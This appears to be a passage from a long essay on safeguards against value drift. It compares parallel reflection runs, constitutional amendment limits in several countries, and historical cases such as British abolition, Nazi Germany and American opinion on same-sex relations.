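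The main objection is that nobody can judge whether a cause is legitimate without relying on values. A factory owner might start to care about safety after a strike that put pressure on him but also made him learn what the work was like. Someone who thinks that workers may withhold their labour will probably call the strike a legitimate way to get his attention, while someone who considers strikes a form of blackmail will not. If the values of the people applying the test have drifted, their idea of manipulation may have drifted too.

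This objection still applies if people are required to reflect on the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that manipulation or oppression can distort a person's reflective judgments about herself just as much as her ordinary desires. If she checks those judgments by reflecting again, the same doubt applies to the new reflection. Philosophers have responded by requiring the reflection to have a suitable history or to be free of distorting factors, but someone then has to decide what counts as distorting.

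A stricter test could also reject any value that someone forms under another person's authority, but this would include the values a woman forms after freely choosing to enter a strict religious order and obey its superior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if such choices can never be autonomous, the idea of autonomy is no longer neutral between ways of life. Anyone applying the test would then be judging which lives are acceptable, although the test is meant to assess only how people came to lead them.

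Christman's later view allows an autonomous person to hold traditional and even authoritarian values. A person can be autonomous if sustained reflection on her commitments, in light of her life story, would not leave her *alienated* from them, meaning that she would feel constrained by them and decidedly want to reject them. Christman sets out this view in *The Politics of Persons*, and a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises two problems. First, people who have never questioned their beliefs could pass, because the reflection is only hypothetical. Second, other people can end up deciding what she would conclude, although Christman wants people to speak for themselves. The reviewer would therefore require at least some actual reflection. Even that wouldn't expose drift, because the self at (90,20) may reflect and still feel at home with her values.

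Tests of cause can still be useful despite the objection. Someone who loves jazz and someone who hates it can agree that the cult treated Elsa wrongly, so judging a cause may require much less agreement than judging an endpoint. People could also agree on a list of forbidden methods before they know whose values it will protect. Such a list would be more reliable against drugging, threats and deception than against one-sided persuasion.

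Even after people find that a change in values was illegitimate, they still have to decide what to do about it. If Elsa leaves the cult and still loves jazz, removing that love against her will would do to her roughly what the cult did. The starting values may also have bad causes, as when children grow up with a hatred of foreigners that leaders stirred up for their own ends. If a society applied the test only to new values, it would protect that hatred from scrutiny, but if it tested every value, it might have few left to judge by.

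Ammann's warning about preventing legitimate change also applies to the other safeguards. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, Ammann argues that expressing values as explicit measures narrows what people notice. Schools that concentrate on grades may neglect wisdom and curiosity, although nobody decided that these don't matter. A distance limit that scores tradition and freedom could lead people to neglect everything it doesn't score, such as friendship or beauty.

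### Comparing several runs of reflection

People who fear that a process will lead to an arbitrary result could run it several times and compare the results before adopting any. A reader of Armstrong's post *Would I think for ten thousand years?* proposed this for simulated copies of a person. The copies would start in slightly different conditions and think for periods ranging perhaps from a week to 10,000 years. The person would learn how closely the copies agreed before learning their conclusions. If they agreed closely, the reader would worry less about the answer.

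Revealing the amount of agreement before the conclusions keeps her from judging how much the agreement matters by whether she likes the conclusions. Otherwise, she might welcome agreement on a conclusion she likes and find excuses to ignore agreement on one she doesn't.

Comparing several paths is the most direct way to detect path-dependence. Suppose that half of all permitted routes from (50,50) lead to (90,20) and half to (10,80). Two randomly chosen runs will reach the same endpoint half the time, but five will do so only about 6% of the time, and ten only about 0.2%. Rare endpoints are harder to find. If one route in ten leads somewhere terrible, ten runs have a 35% chance of missing it, and it takes 44 runs to bring that below 1%.

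Runs that use exact copies and present the same arguments in the same order will reach the same conclusion, so comparing them is uninformative. Varying the order of the arguments, or the people each copy talks to, shows how much the path affects the conclusion. If the starting values also vary, disagreement is harder to interpret because those differences could have caused it. The starting values should therefore differ only slightly, or some runs should share identical ones.

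The length of the runs matters too, since two copies can agree after a short run simply because neither has moved far. If each copy takes independent random steps of 5 points, the two will typically be 20 points apart after eight steps each and 50 apart after fifty. Comparing the results at several lengths would show when the copies begin to diverge, and the person could limit her reflection to the period before that. The reader who proposed parallel runs pointed out that stopping early has its own risk, since having less time to think isn't obviously better than value drift.

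Agreement is weaker evidence if the runs share a bias. If five runs each have an independent 80% chance of correctly answering a yes-or-no question that has a right answer by some standard, and all five agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 0.1%. If there is also a 10% chance that something misleads every run in the same way, the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong rises to about 25%. With twenty runs it rises to about 91%, because twenty independent runs with this error rate would all find the right answer only about 1% of the time. Perfect agreement on a hard question is therefore a reason to suspect a common cause.

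The conditions of the experiment could be that cause. Armstrong compares simulated reflection to locking researchers in a house without internet access for ten years. Researchers today work in different institutions with different cultures, and get some feedback from the world around them. If every copy lost this, they might all go wrong together. Wei Dai thought a person thinking alone for even a few years would probably go mad, so ten solitary copies might agree only because isolation had damaged them in similar ways.

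Another participant would put at least thirty people, and ideally a few hundred, in a simulated town with their friends and families. That makes each run healthier, but as Wei Dai pointed out, someone then has to decide who joins the group, how its members interact, how to settle disagreements and when the rules may change. A bad rule can mislead every town that shares it, but comparing towns with different rules can reveal whether the rules affect the result.

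Without copies, a society could ask several panels of citizens to consider the same question separately, give each panel different experts and a different order of evidence, and compare their conclusions before the panels talk to each other. The panels would not start with exactly the same values, but choosing their members at random from the same population would make them similar on average. They would still share any prejudices common in that population.

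When the runs disagree, they don't show which one to trust. If seven out of ten reach (90,20), more of the routes probably lead there, but that doesn't make it a good place to end up. If the person chooses the result she likes best, she is judging by her present values, as in an endpoint check. With a hundred runs to choose from, she could probably find one that supports what she wanted to do anyway. Taking the average may be no better. The average of (90,20) and (10,80) is (50,50), where she began, and neither of the later selves would want to go back there.

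She could adopt only the conclusions that all the runs share. If every run ends in rejecting cruelty to animals but the runs differ on private property, she would change her mind about the first question and leave the second open. Yudkowsky meant something similar by "coherent" in coherent extrapolated volition, in which a system should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and keep options open where they don't. Adopting only shared conclusions makes the result depend much less on the route, but it means ignoring good ideas that appear in only a few runs.

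Parallel runs could also provide the test that re-anchoring needs. The person at (50,50) would keep her 20-point limit and move the baseline only if separate runs ended at about the same point. If half the runs ended at (66,38) and half at (34,62), the baseline would stay at (50,50). If nearly all of them ended at (38,66), she would have some reason to move it there, which would put (26,82) within her limit. But a bias that took every run to (62,34) would also pass this test, and moving the baseline there would put (74,18) within her limit.

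## What constitutions that restrict their own amendment show

For more than two centuries, societies have written down their principles and restricted how later generations may change them. The drafters of these restrictions resemble the person at (50,50) because they expect their successors to want things the drafters would refuse, and they can only use a written rule to prevent it.

The comparison has limits because a constitution is a set of rules for officials rather than a set of values. Citizens can stop believing in a principle long before anyone repeals the clause that protects it. Judges can also change what a clause requires without anyone amending it, so a count of amendments misses some changes. In 1896 the US Supreme Court decided that segregated railway carriages were compatible with the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In 1954 it decided that segregated schools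 were not, although the wording of the guarantee was the same. By the standard that a state should treat citizens of every race alike, this was moral progress, and it happened without an amendment.

### An election between proposal and decision

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, can change any part of the country's fundamental laws by following the procedure in one of them, *The Instrument of Government* (2024). It must approve identical wording twice, with a general election in between. The proposal must normally reach the chamber at least nine months before the election. Until now, each decision has needed only a majority of those voting. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* says the procedure is meant to protect democracy by leaving time for reflection.

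Requiring one parliament to approve an amendment before an election and another to approve it afterward works more like a cap on pace than like two-sided approval. The amendment takes effect only after the second vote, so neither parliament has lived under it when it votes. Unlike a simple cap on pace, the rule lets voters replace the politicians who proposed the change before it comes to a second vote. Like other caps, it doesn't limit the total change.

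A third of the members can also force a referendum on the proposal, held on election day. Voters can block the proposal but can't adopt it. To block it, the votes against must outnumber those in favour and also exceed half of all the valid votes in the election.

Voting twice on a constitutional amendment doesn't prevent legislators from combining several changes into one step. In November 2026 Sweden's Riksdag gave final approval to a package that makes abortion a constitutional right, allows laws that withdraw citizenship from some people with dual nationality, and allows restrictions on associations that engage in serious crime for gain. According to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026), the first vote was on 20 May, less than six months earlier. Albeu's *Sweden enshrines the right to abortion in its constitution* reports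 that 292 members voted for the package and 51 against. The Left Party and the Greens support the right to abortion but opposed the package because members couldn't vote on the parts separately.

Earlier that month the Riksdag also made future amendments harder to pass. From 1 April 2027, at least half of all members must support the first decision and two thirds must support the second. ConstitutionNet's *Defending Democracy* presents the proposals behind this reform as a response to democratic backsliding in Europe. The Riksdag had voted against holding a referendum on the change.

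Under the old procedure, a bare majority of those voting in the Riksdag could have imposed a two-thirds requirement on everyone after them. The new rule did have enough support to meet its own threshold. The vote count in the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2026) shows 243 votes in favour from five parties alone, more than the 233 out of 349 that an amendment will need in future.

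The harder rule will also protect whatever the fundamental laws contain when it takes effect in April, including the abortion package that comes into force on 1 January. From April, 117 members will be enough to keep the whole package in place, including the parts on citizenship and associations that some supporters of abortion rights disliked. Anyone who makes amendment harder therefore also chooses a baseline, in which recent additions get the same protection as principles that have lasted for generations.

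Norway also requires an election between the proposal and the decision, but its parliament, the Storting, votes only once. Members propose an amendment during the first three years of one term, and the Storting decides on it during the first three years of the next. The Storting's *Consideration of proposed amendments to the Constitution* (2026) states that an amendment needs a two-thirds majority, with at least two thirds of the 169 members present and voting. By that account, 76 votes could be enough, fewer than half of all members. Sweden's new rule prevents this by counting every member, present or not.

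Article 121 of Norway's constitution also restricts the content of amendments, which may not contradict the constitution's principles or alter its spirit. This limits how far an amendment can depart from the original constitution but provides no way to measure the departure. In February 2026 the Storting, Norway's parliament, considered and rejected four proposed amendments, three about the amendment procedure and one to replace the monarchy with a republic. The republic proposal reached the chamber even though abolishing the monarchy might seem to alter the spirit of a constitution written for a kingdom.

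A vague limit on amendments also leaves room for progress. The constitution of 1814 barred Jews from entering Norway, and the Storting lifted the ban in 1851. This was an improvement by the standard that a state shouldn't exclude people for their religion. A strict reader could have counted the ban among the founders' principles, but it was also possible to argue, more generously, that lifting it served their deeper principle of liberty.

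### Principles beyond the reach of any vote

The drafters of West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 had seen the Nazis use legal forms to dismantle a democracy, so Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Legislators may change almost everything else with two thirds of the votes in both chambers. This resembles the permanent floor of 30 points for tradition and freedom.

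Someone still has to decide when an amendment violates a protected principle. In 1968 West Germany amended the Basic Law to let the state tap telephones without telling the people concerned, and to let it replace court review with review by bodies that parliament appointed. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 1970 by five votes to three. The majority thought Article 79(3) prevented legislators from abandoning the protected principles but allowed them to modify the principles for good reason in special situations. The dissenting judges thought it should also protect the principles against gradual decay. The majority's reading might allow cumulative drift through a long series of modifications, if each one looked reasonable and left most of the principle intact.

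India's constitution has no equivalent clause. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its *basic structure*. Courts have since decided case by case what that structure includes. This is close to an endpoint check, because the judges ask whether the amended constitution would still be recognisably the one India adopted. But the judges can't consult the founders, and they may read their own values into the structure. They may also protect their own power. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down an amendment that would have given politicians and outside members a say in appointing senior judges, ruling that it threatened judicial independence.

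### How anchors come loose

If a constitution forbids any change to a principle but lets legislators amend that prohibition in the ordinary way, they can remove the principle in two lawful steps. They repeal the prohibition, and then they repeal the principle.

Portugal adopted a constitution in 1976, two years after a revolution. It called the recent nationalisations irreversible and listed collective ownership of the main means of production among the principles that every later revision had to respect. In 1989 parliament replaced collective ownership on that list with the coexistence of public, private and cooperative sectors. The same revision removed the obstacle to selling nationalised companies. The list still restricts amendments, but it now anchors them to a mixed economy instead of the original principle of collective ownership.

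Hungary's old constitution required four fifths of the members of parliament to approve the procedure for drafting a new one, but only two thirds to amend any part of the constitution, including that requirement. In 2010 a governing alliance won two thirds of the seats with about 53% of the vote. It deleted the four-fifths requirement that summer and adopted a new constitution the following April.

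The extra step protects a principle only if something can change between the two votes. Suppose each parliament has a 30% chance of containing the majority needed to remove a principle. If two parliaments must each take one step, and their chances are independent, the chance of removal drops to 9%. If the same majority can take both steps on the same day, the chance stays at 30% despite the protecting clause.

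Legislators could repeal a protecting rule and then change what it protected, unless the rule also covers itself. Sweden's harder rule will do this, because the amendment procedure is part of one of the fundamental laws it protects. Germany's Article 79(3) doesn't list itself among the things nobody may change, though most German lawyers think it would be pointless if legislators could simply repeal it. Even if they can't, Article 146 allows the German people to replace the whole Basic Law by freely adopting a new constitution.

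In India, the limits on amendment came from a court judgment, so parliament had no clause to repeal. In 1976 it passed an amendment declaring that its power to amend had no limits and that no court could question how it used that power. The Supreme Court struck these provisions down in 1980, ruling that a limited power to amend was itself part of the constitution's basic structure.

Even a strict constitutional anchor can fail if judges decline to enforce it. Honduras's 1982 constitution banned presidents from serving more than one term, made the ban unamendable, and provided that any official who proposed changing it would lose office. In 2015, although Congress had not amended the text, the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court declared the ban inapplicable, reasoning that it violated political rights and freedom of expression. President Juan Orlando Hernández stood again in 2017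 and won a disputed election. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2021, too late to affect that election, that there is no human right to indefinite re-election.

### Whether harder rules mean fewer amendments

These failures haven't made anchors less popular. In *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai counts how many of the constitutions adopted in each period contained unamendable provisions:

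| Period of adoption | Share with unamendable provisions |
|---|---|
| 1789–1944 | 17% |
| 1945–1988 | 27% |
| 1989–2013 | 53% |

Roznai adds that such provisions can have legal force, since courts in India, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Brazil may invalidate amendments that violate protected principles. But the figures measure what drafters wrote, so a provision that later stopped a coup counts the same as one that was never tested. A country that often replaces its constitution can also be counted several times.

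Researchers have also studied whether difficult procedures reduce the number of amendments. Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that the choice of procedure predicts constitutional change less well than *amendment culture*, a society's shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. For example, an earlier study, described in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, classed the German and Japanese constitutions among the hardest to amend. Yet Germany has amended its Basic Law more than sixty times, while Japan made no amendments in the first seventy-five years of its 1947 constitution.

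Ginsburg and Melton had no survey of attitudes, so they measured a country's amendment culture by how often it had amended its previous constitution. The United States scores zero because nobody ever amended its previous constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But amending the Articles required the consent of every state, so the zero may reflect an almost impossible procedure rather than a reluctance to change. Countries often keep their amendment procedure when they replace the rest of the constitution, so some of what looks like the effect of culture in other countries could also be the effect of the old procedure.

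Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, measured culture differently, using the indices that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to compare national attitudes. Across up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries, more individualistic and more long-term-oriented societies amended their constitutions more often, and societies that dislike uncertainty amended them less. Tarabar and Young also point out that measures of procedural difficulty often have no significant correlation with amendment rates, and sometimes correlate in the wrong direction.

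*Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* quotes the political scientist John Burgess to illustrate the older view that the amending clause is the most important part of a constitution. The two views can be reconciled. A two-thirds requirement can block almost every amendment when the large parties are divided, but it blocks very few when they agree, as the 292 votes for Sweden's abortion package suggest. Averages over many countries mix these situations. Drafters may also choose strict procedures because they expect strong pressure for change, which would hide some of the procedures' effect.

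The weak correlation suggests that step limits may not control value drift if they rely on procedure alone. How often a society uses the procedure may depend on its attitudes to change, and those attitudes can drift too. But amendment rates count a spelling correction and the abolition of a monarchy as one amendment each, so the studies don't measure how far any country moved from its founding principles.

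### What the anchors protected

It is hard to tell from an anchor's survival how much it prevented. Article 79(3) has been in force since 1949, but no party that wanted to end German democracy has come near the two-thirds majority needed for any amendment. The clause may have discouraged some attempts, or there may have been few to discourage. India's doctrine has passed a harder test, because a government with a large majority tried to abolish it and failed. In Portugal and Honduras, the anchors failed once the people who controlled the parliament or the court stopped supporting them. Like Gandhi, a constitution needs a friend whose values have not drifted, in this case judges or officials who will still enforce it.

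The anchors that failed weren't all worth keeping. If voters should be able to replace their rulers, the Honduran ban protected something valuable, because it stopped presidents from using their office to stay in power. Whether Portugal's clause was worth keeping depends much more on the reader's values. Someone who believes that workers should own the means of production will see the 1989 revision as the kind of betrayal the clause was meant to prevent, while someone who thinks each generation should choose its own economic system will see the original clause as the mistake.

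The United States has used the same device to protect slavery. Article V of its constitution, the amendment procedure, barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Congress banned these imports from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. By the standard that nobody may own another person, the anchor protected an atrocity for nearly two decades, and its expiry date limited the harm.

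In March 1861, after several southern states had seceded, Congress proposed an amendment with no expiry date that would have prevented any future amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery within a state. The proposal won the necessary two thirds in both chambers, but only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. Less than four years later, two thirds of both chambers had voted to abolish slavery.

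## Would the safeguards have blocked past moral progress?

A safeguard against value drift is useful only if it treats moral progress differently from a change for the worse. One way to test the five safeguards is to apply them to past changes. A useful safeguard would have allowed Britain's abolition of slavery, which was moral progress by the standard that nobody may own another person. It would also have stopped the exclusion of Jews in Germany after 1933, which was a moral disaster by the standard that a state should treat citizens of every descent alike.

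### What a Briton of 1780 would have accepted

In 1787 a small group of activists founded a society in London to abolish the slave trade. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to end slavery itself in most of the empire.

Few people in 1780 could have expected abolition. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all considered it an unalterable part of how the world worked. The Open University notes that moral and political philosophers had mostly taken slavery for granted until John Woolman and his fellow Quakers attacked it. The historian Robert Fogel, quoted by the Sentience Institute, wrote that slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years".

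The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, by contrast, argues in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that almost every moral or religious system had called slavery contrary to nature in some form, and that people then found ways to excuse it. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British slave merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, which makes little sense unless both sides thought slavery was wrong. Many people who learned about the trade were horrified but did nothing. Brown compares them to people today who know that raising animals for meat is cruel and eat it anyway.

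The two pictures are easier to reconcile than they look. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes the old consensus as the view that slavery was a tolerable evil. People who hold this view already condemn slavery, but they don't expect to get rid of it. If most Britons thought this way, abolition changed what they were willing to do about their values more than it changed the values themselves.

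The principles of the time condemned slavery, but only when combined with beliefs that its defenders disputed. One legal defence was that enslaved people were captives from a just war whose captors had spared their lives. By the mid-eighteenth century, Brown says, critics had begun to treat this as a convenient fiction, and anyone who had relied on it could turn against slavery without giving up a principle. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes an American slaveholder, Brisbane, who couldn't refute the antislavery argument without rejecting republican principles. Other slaveholders accepted the Golden Rule but denied that it required them to free anyone.

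New information moved some people quickly. Campaigners circulated a diagram of a slave ship with 454 people in its hold, and the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson thought it horrified everyone who saw it. John Newton already knew what such ships were like. Before he became a priest and wrote "Amazing Grace", he captained slave ships, and he tortured and killed captives himself. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which summarises a lecture by Anderson, reports that Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about any of this until abolitionists began to challenge the trade. Anderson argues that powerful people confuse their own interests with what is right until a social movement contests them. If she is right, more facts would not have changed the mind of a man like Newton.

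A typical Briton of 1780 would probably have approved of less crowded ships, and might have accepted an end to the trade once he had seen the diagram. Even accepting the act of 1833 would have required less change in his views than its purpose suggests. Nearly all abolitionists expected freed people to go on working, according to Brown, and just about everyone on the European side believed in racial inferiority in some form. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* reports that the government raised £20 million, more than a third of its annual budget, to compensate the slave-owners, and that the people they had owned became "apprentices". Someone who disliked slavery and respected property could have accepted those terms in 1780. He would almost certainly have refused the racial equality that later generations demanded.

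### How the German steps seemed at the time

In April 1933 the new German government organised a boycott of Jewish shops and began to dismiss Jewish civil servants. In 1935 it stripped Jews of full citizenship and banned marriages between them and other Germans. In November 1938 Nazi mobs burned synagogues and wrecked Jewish shops across the country. From 1941 the state deported Germany's remaining Jews and murdered most of them.

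In *They Thought They Were Free*, the American journalist Milton Mayer recorded how such steps had seemed to people who lived through them. The book is mainly about ten Germans from a small town in Hesse, whom he interviewed after the war, but the clearest account of the steps comes from an academic colleague who had opposed Nazism in principle and done nothing about it.

The colleague told Mayer that each act was only a little worse than the last. People waited for one great shock that would make others join them in resisting. "Step C is not so much worse than Step B", he said, and anyone who hadn't made a stand at B had no obvious reason to make one at C. He believed that millions would have been shocked enough to resist if the gassings of 1943 had come straight after the "German Firm" stickers on non-Jewish shop windows in 1933. One day he heard his small son say "Jewish swine" and saw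 how much had changed, including that he now accepted things he would have refused a year earlier.

This is one man's memory, and he had a motive to remember the steps as small, because small steps partly excuse him. The laws of 1935 and the violence of 1938 were large and public. His silence also did not amount to approval, because he said that uncertainty and the fear of standing alone kept people quiet, and that after the war began the authorities could punish mere lack of enthusiasm. So events in Germany were partly value drift and partly a dictatorship imposing its will, and procedural rules do little against a government that ignores them.

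### A change with numbers

Since 1973, interviewers for the General Social Survey have asked samples of American adults about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. The possible answers to this question, named *homosex*, include "always wrong" and "not wrong at all". The percentages up to 2021 come from Demo Memo (2022). The last row of the table comes from the survey's unweighted counts for 2022, excluding people who gave no opinion.

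| Year | Not wrong at all | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 11% | 73% |
| 1980 | 14% | 74% |
| 1990 | 13% | 76% |
| 2000 | 29% | 59% |
| 2010 | 43% | 46% |
| 2021 | 61% | 27% |
| 2022 | 61% | 29% |

Downey, in *Sexual morality*, finds that opposition in the same survey rose a little between 2020 and 2024. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports a clearer reversal in a separate series. The share of Americans who call gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 62% by May 2026. Most of the decline was among Republicans, whose figure dropped 21 points to 35%, while the figure for Democrats barely moved.

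The long rise in acceptance was moral progress if adults may love whom they like as long as they harm nobody. Someone who rejects that standard because of scripture would call the change moral decline and want a safeguard to stop it.

### The five rules applied to the three changes

The table gives the most likely result for each rule. Several results depend on a choice that the rule itself leaves open.

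| Safeguard | British abolition | Exclusion of Jews in Germany | American views of same-sex relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided approval | Allows it if only those with power must approve | Allows it on the same terms | Allows changes of mind, but is unclear when generations replace each other |
| Reversibility | Allows it, and allows its repeal | Allows everything before the killing | Allows it, and the recent reversal |
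| Step limit | Allows the slow campaign, but may block emancipation | Allows most steps | Allows it |
| Distance limit | Depends on how people describe the baseline | Blocks it early | Blocks it partway |
| Endpoint check | Probably allows the act of 1833 | Blocks the killing, but perhaps not the early exclusions | Blocks it |

**Two-sided approval** gives no protection in the German case if only those with power must approve. Parliament passed both British acts and later parliaments kept them, but the German parliament, the Reichstag, also passed the laws of 1935 and never objected afterwards. If everybody affected must approve, Jews would have blocked the first German measure, and Caribbean slaveholders would have blocked both British acts. In the American case, Downey finds that people of all ages changed their answers and that younger generations disapproved less than older ones. People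 who changed their minds could give both approvals, while those who died before doing so gave neither.

**Reversibility** permits any law that a later parliament can repeal, so it would have allowed the British acts but also the German dismissals and marriage ban. It would have forbidden the killing, which nobody can undo, but by then nobody with the power to enforce such a rule wanted to. An expiry date also failed to constrain the Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without the Reichstag. The act was limited to four years, but a Reichstag full of Nazis renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939.

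**A step limit** would have stopped the regime from moving directly from shop stickers to gas chambers, but the regime never attempted that. The limit might have blocked the laws of 1935, though a patient government could have split them into smaller ones. In Britain, small steps failed. Brown explains that abolitionists expected slavery to decline on its own once the trade had ended. When it didn't, they proposed a register of enslaved people to prevent smuggling, and then kinder treatment. They pushed for emancipation, at first gradual and then immediate, only after Caribbean slaveholders refused to cooperate. A strict cap on step size could have kept them from ever going beyond kinder treatment. The American change was slow enough to pass most caps, because the share answering "not wrong at all" rose by about 1.5 points a year between 1990 and 2021.

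**A distance limit** would have caught the German chain early, because the constitution of 1919 made all Germans equal before the law and even the first dismissals broke with that. For Britain, the result depends on how the original values are described, since abolition was far from the practices of 1780 but fairly close to the ideal of English liberty. For the American survey, a crude measure is to count each percentage point as a point of distance. A limit of 20 points from 1973 would then have been reached at 31%, which the country passed between the surveys of 2000 and 2002. The limit could not have stopped opinions from changing, but it could have blocked the laws that followed them, such as nationwide same-sex marriage in 2015.

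**An endpoint check** would have blocked the gas chambers, if Mayer's colleague was right about what would have shocked people. It is less likely to have blocked the early exclusions, because 37% of German voters chose the openly antisemitic Nazi party in July 1932, and others might have accepted some loss of Jewish rights. The check would also have blocked the American change, because 73% of respondents in 1973 thought such relations were always wrong.

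The check also has a practical difficulty, which troubled Mayer's colleague. Citing the Latin maxims "Resist the beginnings" and "Consider the end", he said that people can't resist the beginnings unless they foresee the end clearly, and he didn't know how anyone could. He suspected that the end was not even intended when the system began. But regularly comparing the present with the baseline doesn't require foresight. In 1935 a German could have asked whether Germans in 1932 would have accepted what the country had become. This might have revealed the change before it was complete, though probably not before it was dangerous to object.

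### Whom the baseline leaves out

The British results also depend on whose values the baseline includes, which is a serious objection to any anchor. In 1780, enslaved people had no say in Parliament or in the press debates about their future. A limit or check based on that year's values would have protected the values of the people who did have a say, including some slaveholders.

Brown says that even among the abolitionists, none took an interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves, though evidence was available. Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano, who had both been enslaved, published books against the trade in London in 1787 and 1789. By the 1820s enslaved people across the empire were petitioning colonial magistrates for protection. Anderson explains that after emancipation, freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms of free labour, which helped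 shape what others understood by freedom.

Defenders of an anchor can reply that people should add the missing values to the baseline, but how much this helps depends on how they add them. Suppose that 92 of every 100 people give the freedom of the enslaved a score of 30, and the other 8, who are enslaved, give it 100. Including the 8 raises the average only from 30 to 35.6, and they would lose a majority vote. Protecting them requires giving them a veto, but if every group gets one, the slave-owners can veto emancipation.

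Someone therefore has to decide who belongs in the baseline and who gets a veto. In Britain in 1780, Parliament would have decided, and its members included owners of Caribbean plantations but no enslaved people. It would have included enslaved people on equal terms only if it had already made most of the moral change that the baseline was meant for judging. Later generations could correct the baseline, but they would be re-anchoring it towards their own values, with all the risks that brings.

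A one-way rule, under which people may add groups to those whose approval counts but never remove one, could make this decision easier. It would have allowed Britain to include the enslaved and forbidden Germany to strip Jews of full citizenship in 1935, without anyone having to foresee the Holocaust. Of the rules considered here, it best distinguishes the two cases.

But it does so by building in the moral judgment that wider inclusion is better than narrower. Armstrong's seven-step chain is a reason not to trust that judgment everywhere, since each early step widened his concern and the last version wanted to end all life. Limiting the rule to beings who can say what they want would exclude viruses and rocks. It would also exclude infants and animals unless somebody speaks for them, and people would then have to decide who.

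### Whether these changes were progress

All of this assumes that abolition and the acceptance of same-sex relations were improvements. A sceptic can say they look like improvements only to people who already hold the later values.

Holden Karnofsky's *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* answers readers who raised this objection. He uses "moral progress" to mean changes that the person judging considers improvements, not whatever changes happen to occur. They might be improvements because they come closer to an objective truth, rest on better knowledge and reasoning, or are better for some other good reason. Karnofsky doesn't think morality is objective, but he still cares what he would conclude after learning and reflecting more. He expects most readers to agree that greater acceptance of homosexuality was more than a random change, and says only that he deeply disagrees with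 those who don't.

That is candid, but it leaves the sceptic where he was. Karnofsky, in *Future-proof ethics*, offers something more useful when he lists ways in which moral intuitions become distorted. People believe what is convenient for them, copy what is conventional around them, and mistake their revulsion at unfamiliar people for moral insight. One can look for these distortions without first deciding which values are right. The belief that some people are natural slaves was extremely convenient for the people who owned them. (Convenience doesn't prove that a belief is false, and the belief that slavery is wrong is convenient for the enslaved.)

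Schwitzgebel proposed using his twenty-six-parameter model to test whether moral change has a direction. If values followed a random walk, cultures would leave any position between −1 and +1 as easily as any other, and trends would be temporary and run both ways. The alternative in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* is that cultures tend towards the best values. If the best value for some parameter is +0.8, cultures near it should stay or return, and a culture at −0.6 should move up over time, with setbacks. Schwitzgebel suggests surveying the values of many cultures over centuries or millennia, which he admits would be difficult to do well.

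The American survey shows why a short series from one country can't settle this. By the unweighted counts, the share answering "not wrong at all" rose in 14 of the 16 intervals between surveys from 1990 to 2021. If each interval were a fair coin toss, at least 14 rises would happen about 0.2% of the time. But the years of the rise were chosen after seeing the data, and Schwitzgebel's random-walk theory allows a trend to continue for decades or even centuries within one culture. The recent fall also fits both theories, since an arc can have setbacks.

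Slavery is now banned worldwide and no country defends it, but this is better evidence for an arc only to the extent that countries changed independently. If ten cultures each have an even chance of moving in either direction on a question, and they move independently, all ten will move the same way only about once in 500 trials, whereas if nine copy the first, all ten will always move the same way. Brown argues that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, and that without British pressure slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. Haiti is a strong counterexample, because its enslaved people revolted in 1791 and won their freedom before Britain had banned even the slave trade. But if Brown is broadly right about the other countries, the many later abolitions count as only a few independent results.

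Brown also thinks the British movement might not have emerged as it did without the American Revolution, which made slavery a useful accusation in a quarrel between political elites. Such chance events are compatible with an arc of moral progress, but they make it harder to see one in a single history.

Random drift can also move a culture from an extreme towards the middle, so such movement is not evidence of an arc. If values wander at random and turn back whenever they reach −1 or +1, a culture that starts at −0.6 has more room above it than below, and on average it will drift up towards 0. Researchers would have to find cultures gathering at some other point and returning to it. Even then, cultures might gather there because those values make them rich or suit their rulers, so researchers would still need a separate reason to call the values good.

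Philip Kitcher offers a standard for moral progress that doesn't simply restate current opinion. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he argues that morality improves by solving problems, and that people can recognise an improvement without knowing morality's end point. He counts a change as progress if people would endorse it in a conversation that includes everyone affected, uses the best available information, and commits participants to seeking an outcome they can all live with. Anderson defends a similar test, also based on method. *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018) explains that she wants moral inquiry to work more like science, through "experiments in living" and techniques that remove bias. She argues that inquiry is more likely to correct systematic biases when everyone affected takes part in the experiments and in interpreting them.

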